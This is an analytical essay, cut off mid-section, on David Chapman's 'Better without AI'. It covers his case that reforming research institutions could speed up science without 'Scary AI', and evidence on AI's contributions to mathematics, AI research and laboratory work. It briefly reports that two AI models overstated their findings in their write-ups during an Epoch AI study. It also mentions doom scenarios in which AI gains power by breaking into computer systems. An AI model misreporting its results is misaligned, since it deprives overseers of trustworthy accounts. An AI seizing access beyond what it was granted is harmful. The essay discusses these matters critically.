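# David Chapman's proposal for radical scientific progress without "Scary AI"

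## What the book proposes and what Chapman means by "Scary AI"

*Better without AI* is a book by David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, about the dangers of AI and what people can do to reduce them. Chapman published it free on the web in 2023, and a 218-page paperback followed at the end of that December. The fourth of its five chapters addresses an attractive argument for building more powerful AI despite the dangers, which is that it would speed up science and so bring cures and material plenty. Chapman doubts that it would, and proposes that societies get the same benefit by repairing the way they organise research.

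Chapman writes on his main website, *Meaningness*, that he studied mathematics, took his PhD at MIT, and later founded, managed and sold a biotech informatics company. He has therefore worked in the field he criticises and near the laboratory science he wants to accelerate. On the same site, he says that AI is harmful and risky, that the promises of utopia lack any specific substance, and that people can "probably" have the hypothetical benefits without the risks.

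In the introduction to *Better without AI*, Chapman sorts existing worry about AI into two fields. AI ethics deals with the present uses of AI by states and powerful companies, above all unfair discrimination, while AI safety deals with hypothetical future technology that could cause human extinction. He takes both seriously, but his concern is the broad range of dangers in between, which he thinks both have neglected. On the book's front page he calls these "moderate apocalypses" and sets their upper limit at the scale of history's worst wars and oppressions. He thinks existing technology could already cause one. One of his main examples is the recommender system, the software that chooses what people see next on a social media or video site. He thinks these systems have bred new viral ideologies that nobody intended, and that these could end in social collapse.

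Matt Arnold has narrated the book, with Chapman's permission, for a podcast, and Play Podcasts' *Fluidity* listing carries a short summary of nearly every page, from which the plan is easy to follow. In the first chapter, "What is the Scary kind of AI?", Chapman examines what people fear. The second, "Apocalypse now", contains his disaster scenarios. In the third he recommends seven kinds of action:

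- ending digital surveillance
- building computer systems that are secure by design
- mistrusting machine learning
- studying AI with real science and engineering
- resisting the ideologies that algorithms spread
- recognising that AI is probably harmful on balance
- giving it a bad public image

The introduction lists the fourth chapter as "Technological transformation without Scary AI", but the chapter's own opening page is titled "Radical progress without Scary AI". The fifth chapter, "A future we would like", is about what sort of future people want and what part AI might have in it.

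Chapman announced a companion text, *Gradient Dissent*, in March 2023. *Gradient Dissent* makes the technical case against neural networks, the technology behind current AI. He calls them expensive, poorly understood, unfixably unreliable and inherently limited, and wants engineers to replace them with better technology. His proposal about science does not depend on this argument, though one remark in the companion text is relevant to the proposal.

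### What the label covers

"Scary AI" is Chapman's name for the qualitatively different future system that most stories of AI catastrophe assume. The term covers superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. It also covers artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across the whole range of such tasks, and transformative AI, which changes the world on a very large scale, for instance by making technology advance much faster. One can add autonomous agents, which pursue goals of their own. Arnold, in *Fluidity*, summarises the page that introduces the term as saying that no one can explain clearly what would make such a system exceptionally dangerous in a way that current AI isn't. Chapman spends much of the first chapter looking for that missing property, and he considers the candidates one at a time and finds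 most of them inadequate.

In the popular picture, AI is dangerous because it has a mind. It becomes conscious, wants things, makes plans, and takes over. Chapman calls this sort of AI "mind-like". He grants that people have a powerful intuition that intelligence requires some special mental feature, such as self-awareness, but he objects that nobody has a coherent account of what the feature is or what role it plays in intelligent action. He suggests treating mental characteristics as "in the eye of the beholder", and therefore as mostly irrelevant to the risk.

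Chapman similarly argues that AI disaster scenarios don't seem to require "real" agency, though many people dismiss AI risk because a machine can't have real goals or intentions. He also considers agency a nebulous notion to begin with (Arnold's notes to the page link to a video in which white blood cells appear to have it). He is surely right on this limited point, since an automated weapon that picks its own targets kills people whether or not it wants anything. Chapman adds that the tyrant is a distraction as well as a muddle, because people looking for a humanlike agent may overlook systems that do agent-like harm in inhuman ways. Recommender systems fit that description, since we can worry that one could help start a civil war without supposing that it wants to.

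He is just as critical of theories about what an autonomous machine would want, which he thinks assume a simplistic psychology and confuse it with ethics. He believes engineers who built systems on these theories would produce monsters. Chapman also holds that all three words in "artificial general intelligence" mislead anyone trying to understand the risks.

### Power instead of minds

Chapman argues that AI is dangerous when it creates new, large, unchecked pools of power, and that it matters little whether a mind controls them. According to the Fluidity summary, superintelligence should frighten people only insofar as it grants superpowers, and the best defence may be to guard against specific harms from specific, plausible powers.

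Writers on AI risk usually assume that great intelligence would bring great power. They often argue that humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would be more powerful still. Chapman objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution and without any rise in innate intelligence. The enormous gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from better brains either.

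The objection is strong against the idea that intelligence turns into power by itself, but less effective against the weaker claim that intelligence is one of the ingredients. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build up a technological culture and have not done so, which suggests that the process requires a certain level of intelligence, even if intelligence is far from sufficient. Chapman himself concludes only that the role of intelligence in science and technology is mainly unknown.

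Chapman's practical advice follows from his emphasis on power. In many doom scenarios, the AI gains power by breaking into computer systems, which is easy because so few owners have an incentive to secure them. Harmful AI could also use the databases of personal information that companies gather by watching people online. He recommends better security and an end to this surveillance, which would remove both sources of power. People can take these measures without settling whether a machine can have a mind. He accepts that extreme superintelligence scenarios are possible in principle but says no one has any idea how to prevent them, and he focuses instead on moderate catastrophes, where he thinks action can help.

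### A placeholder

"Scary AI" is thus a placeholder. Chapman argues that the people who fear such systems have never defined them well enough to decide which systems qualify. He calls attempts to forecast the arrival of Scary AI futile for the same reason, since nobody has a coherent description of what "it" is. He takes the idea from other people's scenarios without making it more precise, and the capital letter in "Scary" is slightly mocking.

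That is fair as criticism, but it causes trouble when the label is used in a proposal. "Progress without Scary AI" suggests a boundary between what to build and what to avoid, but Chapman describes only the two extremes. One is hypothetical superintelligence, and the other is narrow AI, built for one technical task or a small family of tasks, which he thinks is probably useful and safe. General-purpose text generators such as ChatGPT are neither, yet he still opposes them, because he thinks existing and near-future AIs do more harm than good and that people should shut them down. So when he recommends progress without risky AI, he would give up a good deal more than Scary AI.

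The line also moves with time, since the label refers to a *future* form of AI. In *When engineering gets 100% meta-rational* (2026), Chapman discussed coding agents, programs that write software from general instructions, and many experts' view that these often build complex applications correctly from scratch. He guessed that the talk of AI having made routine programming obsolete was somewhat exaggerated but "moderately true". The term "Scary AI" gives no way to tell whether such a system is already different in kind from the chatbots of early 2023 or just better.

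### The argument in five steps

Chapman comes to science by way of transformative AI. A radical acceleration of technology might be extremely good or extremely bad, he argues, and there are no good explanations of how either would happen. To steer toward the good outcome, people may need to learn what causes technological progress more than they need to reason about AI. That is the task of the fourth chapter, which belongs in part to metascience, the study of how research is done, funded and organised, and of how to improve it. He spreads the reasoning over several pages without numbering it. Put in order, it comes to this:

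1. The best case for powerful AI is that it would speed up science and material progress. Medicine is Chapman's example, and he grants that the motive is altruistic.
2. Nobody has explained how AI would bring this about.
3. Dysfunctional research institutions limit the pace of science now.
4. People can repair those institutions without risky AI.
5. The hoped-for benefit therefore does not justify the risk.

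Chapman suggests that AI "may be unnecessary, or even irrelevant" to progress, and that people may be able to get the benefits without the risks. His claims about institutions are meant to show that AI is unnecessary because a safer route leads to the same progress. He bases the separate claim that AI is irrelevant, meaning that it would not help in any case, on his doubts about what intelligence and automated experiments could contribute to research.

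The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that the risk is large, which the first two chapters have to establish. Without the opening step, that faster science is the best case for powerful AI, Chapman has shown only that one benefit fails to justify the risk. Someone who wants powerful AI for another reason, such as keeping up with a military rival, would have no reason to stop even if Chapman were right about laboratories.

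The second step is weak, because the lack of an explanation for how AI would speed up science is a poor reason to think that it won't. Chapman himself gives a counterexample in *Gradient Dissent*, where he complains that researchers arrived at current AI by varying mechanisms experimentally, with no theoretical principles to guide them, but concedes that the resulting systems "can do amazing things". If capabilities have come without explanations before, they may do so again. The step works better as a point about the burden of proof. People who want to run a grave risk on everyone's behalf ought to be able to say what the benefit is and how it would arrive, and Chapman thinks they can't.

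### If AI does speed up science

Suppose the second step fails, and powerful AI would speed up research a great deal. The claims about institutions then aren't quite enough to support the conclusion on their own. Better-run research would still deliver faster progress, but the risk has to be justified by the *extra* progress AI would bring beyond what reform achieves. Reform doesn't necessarily make that extra progress small.

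For example, suppose science now moves at a pace of 1, and reform and AI would each triple that pace on their own. If the two effects multiply, together they give a pace of 9. AI then adds 2 to an unreformed system but 6 to a reformed one, so reform strengthens the case for AI. If instead something else, such as the time that experiments take, limits the pace to 3.5, reform alone reaches 3 and AI adds only 0.5. Chapman's conclusion is much more likely to hold in the second case, and which case is closer to reality is a factual question about what slows research down.

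Chapman argues that people can repair research institutions, which doesn't mean they will. If they don't, the realistic alternative to progress with AI is the present slow pace, and people will die of diseases that faster science would have cured.

Chapman can still keep his conclusion, but he needs other support for it. He can argue that the danger is too great to justify even a large gain in speed, and that humanity can recover from late cures but perhaps not from a catastrophe. That argument depends entirely on the size of the risk. Or he can argue that the AI that speeds up science need not be the dangerous kind, as his acceptance of narrow AI already suggests. Anthony Aguirre makes a similar case at greater length in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He argues that "Tool AI" can provide almost everything people want without artificial general intelligence, and that it would still support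 an enormous industry under limits on computing power meant to prevent superintelligence. This kind of argument is compatible with AI being good for science, but it only works if useful systems can be separated from dangerous ones. Chapman's notion of "Scary AI" is too vague to provide a criterion for separating them.

In the introduction, Chapman writes that people who worry about AI have collected a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible bad scenarios, but none that leads to a good outcome. He would change his mind if someone found a specific path to a beneficial future with a minimal chance of catastrophe along the way; until then, "we should shut AI down." Showing that AI makes discoveries, even a great many, would address only the benefit, because Chapman would still want to know what else the same systems could do and who could stop them.

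## Why Chapman doubts that superintelligence would speed up science

In four pages of the book's fourth chapter, Chapman argues that nobody has explained how AI would speed up science. He begins with the kind of AI he would allow, then discusses what intelligence contributes to research and how much AI could gain by automating experiments. He published these pages in 2023, when AI had few successes in science, so readers can now compare his doubts with several years of results.

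### Narrow AI as the exception

The first page is titled "What kind of AI might accelerate technological progress?", and Chapman's answer is narrow AI. According to the summary on Play Podcasts, he thinks systems specialised for particular technical tasks are "probably feasible, useful, and safe" and wants people to build those instead of superintelligence.

The best-known system of this sort in 2023 was AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, called it the biggest success of AI in science so far. AlphaFold 2 does one job and has no plans of its own. It also depended heavily on laboratory work, since DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment over roughly five decades.

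If narrow AI is useful, there is at least one understood way for AI to speed up science. Chapman's remaining doubt is whether a general system, able to do everything a scientist does, would add much to a good set of specialised tools. *Keep The Future Human* similarly argues that the world doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist, because it already has human ones and can give them better tools.

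Read literally, the exception contradicts Chapman's call to shut down existing AI. AlphaFold 2 already existed when he wrote that, and it is a neural network, the technology he wants engineers to replace. A more charitable reading is that he is judging AI as a whole and would exempt scientific tools from the shutdown.

He would then need a rule for deciding what to exempt, and narrowness is a poor one. Recommender systems, one of his main examples of dangerous existing AI, are narrow. Narrow medical software can do harm too. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs in training had been whether a doctor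 had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model had learned partly from diagnoses that doctors had already made.

AlphaFold 2 is safer than either of these mainly because of how people use it. A specialist reads the prediction and can check it in a laboratory before anyone's health depends on it. Unchecked power, which Chapman emphasizes, would be a better criterion than narrowness, though he would then have to judge each system by its use.

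### What intelligence contributes

In "What is the role of intelligence in science?", Chapman argues that people who discuss transformative AI rely on unstated models of both science and intelligence. He doesn't ask for exact definitions of either, but he thinks it matters if those models are wrong (summarised in Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?*, 2024).

Chapman presumably has in mind a simple model in which science is solving problems and intelligence is the ability to solve them, so more intelligence means more science. Arnold's notes to the page link to Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which contains a similar objection. Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to knowledge built up and shared by many people. She also points out that tasks differ in how much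 room they leave for improving on human performance. Economic history offers some support. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker draws on the work of Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, to argue that whether progress lasts depends mainly on the institutions that carry knowledge, and only secondarily on intelligence.

None of this shows that intelligence contributes little, because intelligence could be insufficient on its own and still be the factor in shortest supply.

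On the next page, "What do unusually intelligent people do?", Chapman suggests that anyone who wants to know what a superintelligent AI might do, and how, could start by studying what the most intelligent humans do, and that anyone who wants faster science could study the best scientists. This is sensible advice, and psychologists have already followed some of it. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson et al., 2010) reviewed studies that tested the mathematical ability of gifted American children at around the age of 13 and followed them for decades. Even within the top one per cent, those with higher scores were more likely to earn doctorates in science, publish research and hold patents. Interests and willingness to work long hours also made a difference. So extra ability keeps helping even near the top of the human range, but the data cannot show whether the same holds far beyond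 it.

Arnold's notes to this page also link to *Catnip immunity and alternatives*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. Many cats don't respond to catnip, and part of the essay calculates the order in which an owner should try substitutes. This clever calculation saves the owner some wasted purchases, but finding out which substitute works still requires buying the herbs and offering them to the cat.

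### Experiments and the speed limit

"Limits to experimental induction" covers that last step. Experimental induction means drawing general conclusions from many experiments. Chapman holds that progress requires experiments, and that the proposals for speeding up progress by having AI automate experiments appear to be mistaken.

The first half of this is hard to dispute. Several theories usually fit the existing data, and a better mind can list more of them, but deciding between them takes a new observation. In medicine, which Chapman uses to illustrate the hope for AI, nobody can deduce whether a new drug will damage the liver after a year of use, so some patients have to take it for that long to find out.

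How much this matters depends on how researchers spend their time. If thinking takes a share *p* of a project's time, and AI makes thinking *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project, invented here rather than taken from Chapman, requires three months of thinking and seven of laboratory work, so that *p* is 0.3. An AI that thinks ten times faster would cut the total from ten months to 7.3, a speedup of about 1.37 times. Even if thinking took no time, the laboratory work would still take seven months, so the speedup could not exceed about 1.43 times. If nine of the ten months were thinking, the same AI would finish in 1.9 months, and the speedup would approach tenfold as the AI got faster.

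The formula's main weakness is that it treats the experiments as fixed. If the AI also planned so well that half of the laboratory work became unnecessary, the first project would take about three and a half months, nearly three times faster than before. The formula also leaves out experiments that computation could replace, as AlphaFold 2 does for many protein structures, and how many projects a society can run at once. But it also omits a source of delay, since ideas would have to wait if AI produced them faster than laboratories could test them.

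Chapman's case depends a good deal on whether intelligence can choose better experiments. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (2022), Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman simulated a community of scientists to compare ways of choosing experiments. The simulated agents built theories from their results and learned from one another. Some picked experiments to confirm a theory, some to refute one, some to settle a disagreement between theories, and some at random. The agents that chose at random ended up with the most informative and predictive theories. Those guided by theory gathered less varied data, which were easier to explain, so their theories looked successful while badly misrepresenting the simulated world.

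This result supports Chapman's suspicion of intelligence more than his suspicion of automation. If random choice works best, a brilliant planner adds nothing, but a robot that performs thousands of varied experiments without a theory would be very useful. An AI that picked experiments to test theories it already favoured could also go wrong faster than people do, and with more confidence. But random choice only works if the samples cover the possibilities reasonably well, and a chemist who mixed reagents at random would get mostly useless mixtures. Experiments also differ greatly in cost, so the result probably applies best to cheap experiments within a field that researchers have already defined.

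A program called Melvin shows what unguided search can do in such a field. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote it to design quantum optics experiments by trying combinations of standard parts and calculating what each would produce. It found a design that allowed a stalled experiment to proceed. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment with Krenn, told Quanta Magazine for *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions?* (2025) that he attributed the advance more to speed than to creative insight. He felt the team could have found the design too, but acknowledged that they hadn't.

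### Amodei's answer

Chapman complained in 2023 that there was no good explanation of how AI would accelerate science. The strongest attempt to give one is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei trained as a biophysicist, and the essay's longest section is about biology and health.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, and he asks what would still hold it back. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns to argue that extra intelligence helps with a task only until something else runs short, just as extra pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. His list of possible limits includes the need for data and the speed of the physical world, since cells and animals take time to grow. These are also Chapman's objections. Because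 of such limits, Amodei rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within days.

He nevertheless expects high returns to intelligence in biology. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress, and that many of these are tools or techniques, such as gene editing and cheap genome sequencing. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and some could have come much earlier. He therefore thinks AI could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often by designing experiments, inventing new methods of measurement and analysing data, with robots or human assistants doing the physical work. He argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect is quicker to test. He concludes that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology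 into five to ten years.

After this essay, Chapman can't fairly say that nobody has explained how, but he can still say that the explanation is wrong. One of its main examples is weaker than it looks. Amodei says that biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. For most of that time, though, they didn't know it was part of an immune system. According to Eric Lander's history, *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), Japanese researchers noticed some strange repeated sequences of DNA in 1987 without knowing what they were for. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica worked out in 2003 that they were probably part of an immune system, and a team at a food company proved it by experiment in 2007. Gene editing followed within about five years.

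But the history doesn't entirely support Chapman. Mojica got his idea by comparing the sequences with databases of known viruses, and a fast, tireless reader could have made the same comparison as soon as the databases were large enough. The discovery required both the data and somebody who thought to look. The case doesn't support a tenfold gain, but it suggests that some useful discoveries could be made from data scientists already have.

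### Mathematics and AI research

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so *p* in the formula is close to 1 and there is almost no ceiling on what faster thinking could do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. djbinder also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might depend more on search than on understanding. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

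Chapman's suggestion that AI may be irrelevant to progress has therefore failed in mathematics. His argument about experiments survives, because it had least force in that field. The lack of an explanation was a poor guide to what AI could do there, since AI produced results without anyone first settling what intelligence is.

Research on AI itself lies between mathematics and laboratory science, because it requires experiments but they run on computers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured how well AI chooses those experiments. They set eight open-ended research tasks and had Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, design the experiments and draw the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. They compared the model with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited human experts. The model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as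 efficiently, and that efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This bears on the gap in the formula. If the same efficiency held in the hypothetical ten-month project, and thinking took no time, seven months of experiments would shrink to about three, and the project would finish 3.3 times as fast instead of 1.43 times. The model was compared with human experts, so it's unclear whether it would also have beaten random choice, which did best in Dubova and her colleagues' simulation. It's also unclear whether the model's judgement transfers to biology, where experiments are slower and results are noisier.

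Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported a less favorable result the same month in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent such a method.

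The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that, at least in AI research, models may be better at choosing experiments on a given question than at inventing a new method. That would be a serious problem for Amodei's argument, because he expects most of the gain to come from new methods. But Epoch AI tested only one invention, and models improve quickly, so this may not be a lasting limit.

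### Laboratory science

The real test of Chapman's claim about experiments is in research that involves handling cells, chemicals and patients. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman discusses two systems that the journal *Nature* published together, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Both generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse data, and in hours they did reading and interpretation that would normally take a team weeks or months.

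Some of their ideas have held up in the laboratory. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Juraj Gottweis and colleagues (2025) found that drugs the system proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited tumour cells in a dish. In *Robin*, Ali Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) describe how the system of that name worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. Human researchers tested these on cultured cells, then Robin analysed the results and proposed another round, which led to ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for glaucoma.

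These are real contributions, but people still had to run the experiments that AI proposed, at the usual speed. In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher of science says such systems have a mixed record, because they detect correlations that people miss but lack common sense, and so can recommend unrealistic or irrelevant experiments.

In a closer test of Chapman's claim, machines both designed and ran the experiments. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a project that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. GPT-5 designed batches of chemical mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, it had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Chapman's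 view that automating experiments wouldn't help is wrong for this kind of work. But the conditions were favourable, because each reaction was small and quick, success was measured by a single number, and the team was optimising a known process rather than discovering an unknown mechanism.

In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer expects the gains from AI to depend on how physical an experiment is. He contrasts Kosmos, an AI system that can make 200 runs in half a day because its experiments are computations, with materials science, where a furnace takes as long as it always did. Investors seem to have noticed this constraint, since Periodic raised $300 million in its first funding round in September 2025 to build physical laboratories.

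Medicine is further along that scale than materials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Zuojun Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. Insilico found the molecule in about 18 months, which is fast, but the first results on whether the drug might work took more than three more years, and larger trials still have to follow.

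## How Chapman would speed up science instead

Chapman's alternative takes up three pages of the chapter. He tells institutions to stop obstructing researchers, asks whether ordinary scientists could learn to work the way the best ones do, and recommends encouraging the close-knit groups that have produced many breakthroughs.

### Getting out of the way

The boldest of the three pages is "Stop obstructing scientific progress!" According to Fluidity's *Scientific Progress Without AI* (2024), Chapman thinks people already know how to accelerate science dramatically, and that the method is to stop obstructing it. The people who run funding agencies, universities and journals would have to act.

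Researchers spend nearly half their time on administration, according to another critique of research institutions, the Federation of American Scientists' *Algae as Analogy in an Age of Disruption and Transition Complexity*. UKRI, Britain's main public funder, approves about 19% of applications, according to The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*. Universities judge scientists by the grants they win and the papers they publish, so scientists who want to keep their jobs choose safe projects that will reliably yield papers.

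Competing for grants takes a lot of researchers' time. Danielle Herbert and colleagues (2013) estimated that Australian researchers spent about 550 working years preparing some 3,700 proposals for a single round of medical funding, of which about a fifth succeeded. Fast Grants, a private fund set up during the pandemic, showed that a funder can decide within days. When its founders surveyed the scientists it supported, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding as they liked.

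One way to reduce this burden is to fund scientists based on work they have already done. Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026) recommends this on the grounds that reviewers are much better at assessing finished research than at predicting which plans will succeed. But young scientists have little finished research to show, so funders would need a separate way to fund them.

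If administration takes nearly half of researchers' time, abolishing all of it would at most about double their time for research. The real gain would be smaller, because some paperwork protects patients or prevents fraud. Any larger gain would have to come from scientists choosing better projects once they were free to.

### Learning from the best scientists

In "How to science better", Chapman asks what exceptional scientists do differently from mediocre ones, and whether the mediocre ones can learn it. Heads of laboratories and graduate schools would act on the answers by changing how they train researchers.

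There is good evidence that teachers matter. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied mathematics students in Germany after the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors. Some departments lost their best mathematicians and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the students. Doctoral students in departments that lost eminent professors later had worse careers.

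In a study of American scientists, *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi (2020) compared students of future prizewinners with similar students of mentors who had similar records at the time but never won. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes or reach comparable distinction. They did best when they worked on topics different from their mentor's, which suggests that they had learned a way of working and not just a subject. But prizewinners may also have been better at spotting talent, which the matching can't fully rule out.

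Neither study shows that a course could teach this skill to thousands of people. It seems to pass from person to person over years, so the number of excellent mentors limits how fast it can spread. Researchers have also tried to identify the skill directly. The John Templeton Foundation's *Using Big Data to Quantify and Cultivate Genius* describes a project to compare exceptional figures with contemporaries in the same fields, partly to learn how a society can encourage more such figures.

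### Scenius

Chapman's last remedy is "scenius", the unusual creativity of a group or scene rather than a lone genius. He argues that the breakthroughs behind great progress depend on uncommon social groups and their practices, and that people should encourage both. The page's web address contrasts "human scenius" with "artificial genius", so he evidently means scenius as the alternative to superintelligence.

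The musician Brian Eno coined the word, and Arnold's notes link to an essay about it by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly, in *Scenius, or Communal Genius*, gives examples such as the Bloomsbury Group of writers and Paris in the 1920s. He names four conditions that help a scene:

- Members appreciate one another, so they applaud risks and compete in a friendly way.
- They share new tools and techniques as soon as they invent them.
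- When one member succeeds, the whole group benefits.
- The surrounding institution or neighbourhood tolerates their odd behaviour.

Funders could support groups instead of individuals, and universities could stop ranking colleagues against one another. SenseNets' *From Genius Science to Scenius Science* makes the related argument that many scientists value collaboration but their tools and metrics isolate them.

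Kelly thinks nobody can create a scenius on purpose, and that the best an institution can do is avoid killing one that has already appeared. OSV's *Anatomy of a Scenius* objects that if scenius is a matter of luck, the word is little more than a label. If Kelly is right, Chapman's third remedy is largely the same as his first, since both amount to leaving good people alone.

The list of famous scenes is also a poor guide to what causes breakthroughs, because people forget the friendly, tolerant groups that achieved nothing. Waldinger's second study of the German dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), avoids this problem. He looked at the scientists who stayed behind and found that losing even very good colleagues in their own department did not make them less productive. An ordinary department isn't a scenius, so this doesn't refute Kelly, but it suggests that putting talented people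 in one building is not enough.

Close groups can also shut others out. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a leading life scientist died young, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Mutual appreciation may help a scene early on but harm its field later.

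### Is science slowing down?

Chapman's remedies matter most if something has gone wrong with science. The best-known evidence of a problem is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the rate of technological growth divided by the number of researchers, after adjusting for researchers' pay. In the American economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. Growth continued because research effort rose 23-fold. In computing, keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In medicine, UnHerd (2023) reports that the cost of developing a new drug doubles every nine years.

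These figures show that each researcher now adds a smaller percentage to technology, but each may still discover as much as before in absolute terms, because one per cent of a large stock of technology is more than one per cent of a small one.

A second line of evidence is more disputed. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored each paper from −1 to 1 based on how later work cited it. The score moves toward 1 when later work cites the paper without its sources, because the paper has presumably replaced them. It moves toward −1 when later work cites the sources too, because the paper has built on them. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

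In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) attribute the reported decline to missing data. A paper with no recorded sources gets the top score as soon as anyone cites it, and many such papers have sources that the database failed to record. These errors are more common among old papers, so old science looks more disruptive than it was. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains after they exclude papers with no recorded sources.

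The reported size of the original decline is therefore unreliable, and Chapman would do better to rest his case on Bloom et al.'s "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", although its title suggests a rival explanation.

### If ideas are getting harder to find

Research productivity may have fallen because researchers made the easy discoveries first. UnHerd notes that this common explanation absolves scientists and their institutions of responsibility, which is a reason to be suspicious of it but doesn't make it false. Evidence from computer chip research supports it. Companies do most of that research, under strong commercial pressure and without grant committees or tenure reviews, yet its productivity has fallen even faster than that of research across the economy, so bad academic institutions can't be the main cause of the decline in chip research.

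The two explanations can both be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about reform. A simple version of the model that Bloom and his co-authors use is

growth rate = *d* × *S* / *A*^*b*

where *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology already reached, *d* is how effectively researchers work, and *b* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Better institutions raise *d*. If they double it, growth doubles at first. But *A* then rises faster, so the next improvements become harder sooner, and growth gradually falls back to its old rate.

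The reform would still produce a lasting gain. On the figures above, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady. Doubling researchers' effectiveness has the same effect as doubling their number, so it would eventually put the economy about 13 years further ahead than it would otherwise have been. A tenfold improvement would put it about 43 years ahead. These gains are valuable, above all for people who are ill now, but each happens only once. The growth rate could rise permanently only if institutions kept improving, or if a continuing decline in them were halted.

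The model also gives a reason to want AI. Long-run growth depends on *S*, and Crawford (2023) notes that if the world's population levels off, it may eventually run out of people to add to research. AI systems that could do a researcher's whole job would remove that limit, at least until laboratories and clinical trials became the bottleneck. So if ideas are getting harder to find, reform is less valuable than Chapman hopes, and the case for AI may be stronger.

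### Paying for people instead of projects

The best-known test of a reform like Chapman's is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It compares two ways of funding American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for specific projects for three to five years and is strict about renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, funds individual scientists. They could change direction, expected a lenient first review after five years, and had time to wind down if the institute dropped them.

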